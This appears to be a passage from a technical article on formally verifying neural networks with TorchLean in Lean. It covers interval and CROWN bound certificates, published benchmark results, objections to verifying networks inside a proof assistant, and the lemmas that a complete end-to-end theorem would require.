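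A network that comes from elsewhere must still be imported. For competition problems, a Python script reads the ONNX and VNN-LIB files and writes their contents to a JSON file, which Lean turns into a graph. The proof does not cover this script. If the script transposed a square weight matrix, the Lean proof would be valid but about the wrong network, as happened with the Imandra checker in the earlier example.

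George and colleagues also cite a formally verified network converter for Rocq, which Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov published in 2025. Such a converter could replace part of the script once ONNX has a formal semantics.

### Checking bounds against the definition

TorchLean verifies properties by bounding the values in the graph. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. The toy network again shows how this works:

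y = −ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 3 and the second a value between 0 and 1. The output y is therefore between −3 and 2. These bounds prove that y never reaches 4, but they don't prove that y never exceeds 1, even though it never does.

A method called CROWN obtains tighter bounds by expressing them as linear functions of the inputs. The first ReLU's input is never negative, so its output is exactly 2x₁ + x₂. The second ReLU's input, z₂ = x₂ − x₁, lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(z₂) is never above the straight line (z₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both into the formula gives

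y ≤ −(2x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁ + 1) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

An outside verifier can search for good bounds and supply them as a certificate. TorchLean's checker then recalculates each node's bounds using the operators of the graph in Lean. George and colleagues proved the interval method sound for supported operators, but their proofs for CROWN cover only some operators.

TorchLean could not directly check Marabou's proof trees, because it accepts that a ReLU is active or inactive only if the interval bounds already imply it. A TorchLean certificate can instead divide the input region into parts and bound the network on each part.

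In the published results, TorchLean verified none of 30 competition problems about recognising handwritten digits with its interval bounds, and six with its CROWN bounds. An outside program verified 13 using α-CROWN, which adjusts the bounding lines to tighten the result. When TorchLean imported the adjusted lines, its time fell from 22.60 to 14.21 seconds, but it still verified only six problems. Lean does not guarantee the outside program's other results unless TorchLean's checker accepts their bounds.

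Even the six are not theorems in the usual sense. The checker, a program written in Lean, accepted the bounds, but Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs, did not check a proof that they hold for the network. For speed, the checker used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, and the kernel cannot check calculations with those. Rounding could make a calculated bound slightly too tight. To avoid this, George and colleagues also provide interval arithmetic for 32-bit numbers, with proofs that each operation's resulting interval contains the exact value.

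### Six objections to this approach

Daggitt and colleagues give six reasons for not building Vehicle inside a proof assistant, which would have put the network and its specification in the same logic. TorchLean partly addresses some of these objections.

PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, and a trained network may have millions of weights. TorchLean goes beyond the limit of three operators but does not resolve the concern about size. The network George and colleagues describe most fully in their certification results is a linear classifier with 640 weights. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and TorchLean's checker certified 318 of them against small changes to the pixels. Checking took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average, so checking time is not an obstacle for small networks, at least.

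Daggitt and colleagues needed machine-learning libraries to train a network to satisfy a specification, but they knew of no proof assistant that could work with modern ones. TorchLean can train networks itself and exchange weights with PyTorch. But one stage of training and testing a controller took 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python. TorchLean can run faster on graphics processors, but the proof doesn't cover the code that runs on them.

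The third objection is that translating a specification into queries may take too much computation in a proof assistant when the input tensors are large. TorchLean doesn't test this, because it uses a Python script to extract the constraints from VNN-LIB. The graph work suggests proving the translator correct once, then compiling it and running it as an ordinary program. Gocht and colleagues' verified encoders ran quickly, but nobody has tried this with a language as rich as Vehicle's.

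One objection to defining networks inside a proof assistant is that engineers often deploy them on specialised chips, and Daggitt and colleagues know of no proof assistant that supports this. TorchLean does not remove the objection. It can generate PyTorch code from its graph, which engineers could pass to their usual tools, but this adds another translation. George and colleagues also assume that real hardware agrees with their model of 32-bit arithmetic. Vehicle proves nothing about the chip either, so the objection is mainly about convenience.

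Tools built inside one proof assistant are not available in others. TorchLean's theorems are in Lean, so an engineer with a model of the car in Rocq could not use them directly. Vehicle exports to four systems, but Lean is not one of them. A shared certificate format would help, because each proof assistant could have its own checker. One already exists for 0–1 constraints, with verified checkers in both HOL4 and Lean.

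The last objection is that machine-learning engineers are unlikely to use tools that require them to work in a proof assistant. TorchLean imitates PyTorch, which may make Lean less intimidating, but users still have to write Lean code, and George and colleagues offer no evidence about whether engineers will do so.

Daggitt and colleagues also accept that Vehicle's users cannot reason about a network's internals in the proof assistant, and they know of no practical case that requires it. An engineer doesn't need the network's weights to prove that the car stays on the road, but a certificate checker inside the proof assistant does need them, because the certificate is about those weights.

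### What a complete theorem would state

A complete theorem about a network would state that, for the function denoted by a particular file under a particular semantics, the specification holds. Write b for the contents of the car's ONNX file and ⟦b⟧ for the function it denotes. The theorem would be that for all x₀ and x₁ between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < ⟦b⟧((x₀ + 4)/8, (x₁ + 4)/8) + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25.

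Vehicle's exported axiom has the same form, but its controller is a function without a definition. When the network is defined inside the proof assistant, replacing the network file changes the statement, so an old proof cannot be mistaken for a proof about the new network. The semantics must also specify whether the arithmetic uses real or 32-bit numbers.

The proof would assume that some pair of readings violates the specification, then show that each translation preserves the violation, so the verifier's constraints must have a solution. A checked certificate rules out any such solution, which contradicts the assumption. This argument requires the first four lemmas below. The fifth extends the result to the running system.

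| Lemma | What exists |
|---|---|
| The parser turns the file b into a graph that computes ⟦b⟧ | Missing for ONNX, which has no complete formal semantics |
| If the specification fails, at least one query has a solution | An Agda proof for a restricted form of Vehicle's language, and a pen-and-paper argument for the full algorithm |
| Every solution of a query gives a solution of the verifier's constraints | Missing for Marabou; TorchLean avoids these constraints by bounding the graph directly |
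| If the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution | Proved in Imandra for Marabou's certificates without bound lemmas; proved in Lean for interval bounds |
| The deployed program computes ⟦b⟧, or stays close enough to it | Proofs in Lean relating two models of 32-bit arithmetic, for calculations without overflow; agreement with real hardware is an assumption |

The second lemma also needs a verified parser if the query passes through a VNN-LIB file.

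The existing proofs can't be combined as they are, because the definition of a network differs between them: it is a function of one number in Agda, a matrix with bounds and ReLU constraints in Imandra, and a graph in Lean. Someone would have to restate the proofs in one system or prove that the definitions agree.

Developers could prove a complete theorem without loading millions of weights into a proof assistant's logic. Following Gocht and colleagues, they could prove that whenever a checking program accepts a network file, specification and certificate, the specification holds for the function that the file denotes. The program could then run outside the proof assistant on each new network. To use its answer in a proof about the car, an engineer would still have to import the answer as an axiom or run the program inside the proof assistant.
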